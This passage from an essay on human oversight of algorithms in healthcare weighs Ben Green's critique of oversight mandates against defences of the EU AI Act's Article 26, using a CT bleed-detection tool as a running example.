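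Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so she can't say how often blame is misplaced. Some overseers who are blamed did have control. If the bleed was obvious on the October scan, the radiologist could have seen it with or without a flag. The idea is most useful as a warning about which facts an inquiry will find first. It will find the signature on the report, but the decision to connect the scanner without a trial may not be written down anywhere.

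### Do oversight mandates legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, made a broader criticism in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. He also argued that promising a human the final say lets an agency adopt a flawed or contentious algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard. This gives the public a false sense of security and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it.

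The health-cost algorithm fits the first argument, since doctors with a say over enrolment barely changed its racial pattern. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar case about medicine in a Lancet viewpoint, which HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises. They write that having a human in the loop works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", and blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

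Green's second argument is harder to test. It holds only if some organisations would have rejected or fixed a system had they been unable to promise human review. Some probably would have, but a hospital short of radiologists might buy the same CT tool with or without an oversight rule, and its patients could be worse off without the rule.

This is the main defence of mandates. Article 26 obliges the hospital to appoint somebody to oversee the tool, and it gives a radiologist something to cite when she asks for training or when a manager complains that she overrules the tool too often. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, risk management and monitoring, so it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. And the power to stop a system can be valuable even if people are poor at checking single outputs, as the October case shows.

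McClune thinks AI systems penalise the person the act relies on to override them, and wants oversight to be a real, funded job. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also considers nominal oversight insufficient where clinicians can't reliably detect errors or have no time to look for them. It recommends stronger controls in advance for diagnosis and treatment than for paperwork.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the justification. For the CT tool, the evidence could come from a session with planted errors. If the radiologists caught only one in five of the bleeds the tool missed, the hospital could no longer present their signature as the safeguard. It would have to limit the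 tool to scanners where it performs well, pay for a second reading, or not buy it.

Such a requirement would delay useful tools as well as bad ones, and small hospitals might not be able to run the tests alone. The results would also eventually go out of date. A test in September would have measured how the hospital's radiologists coped with the tool's mistakes on the old scanners, but by October they were facing different mistakes.
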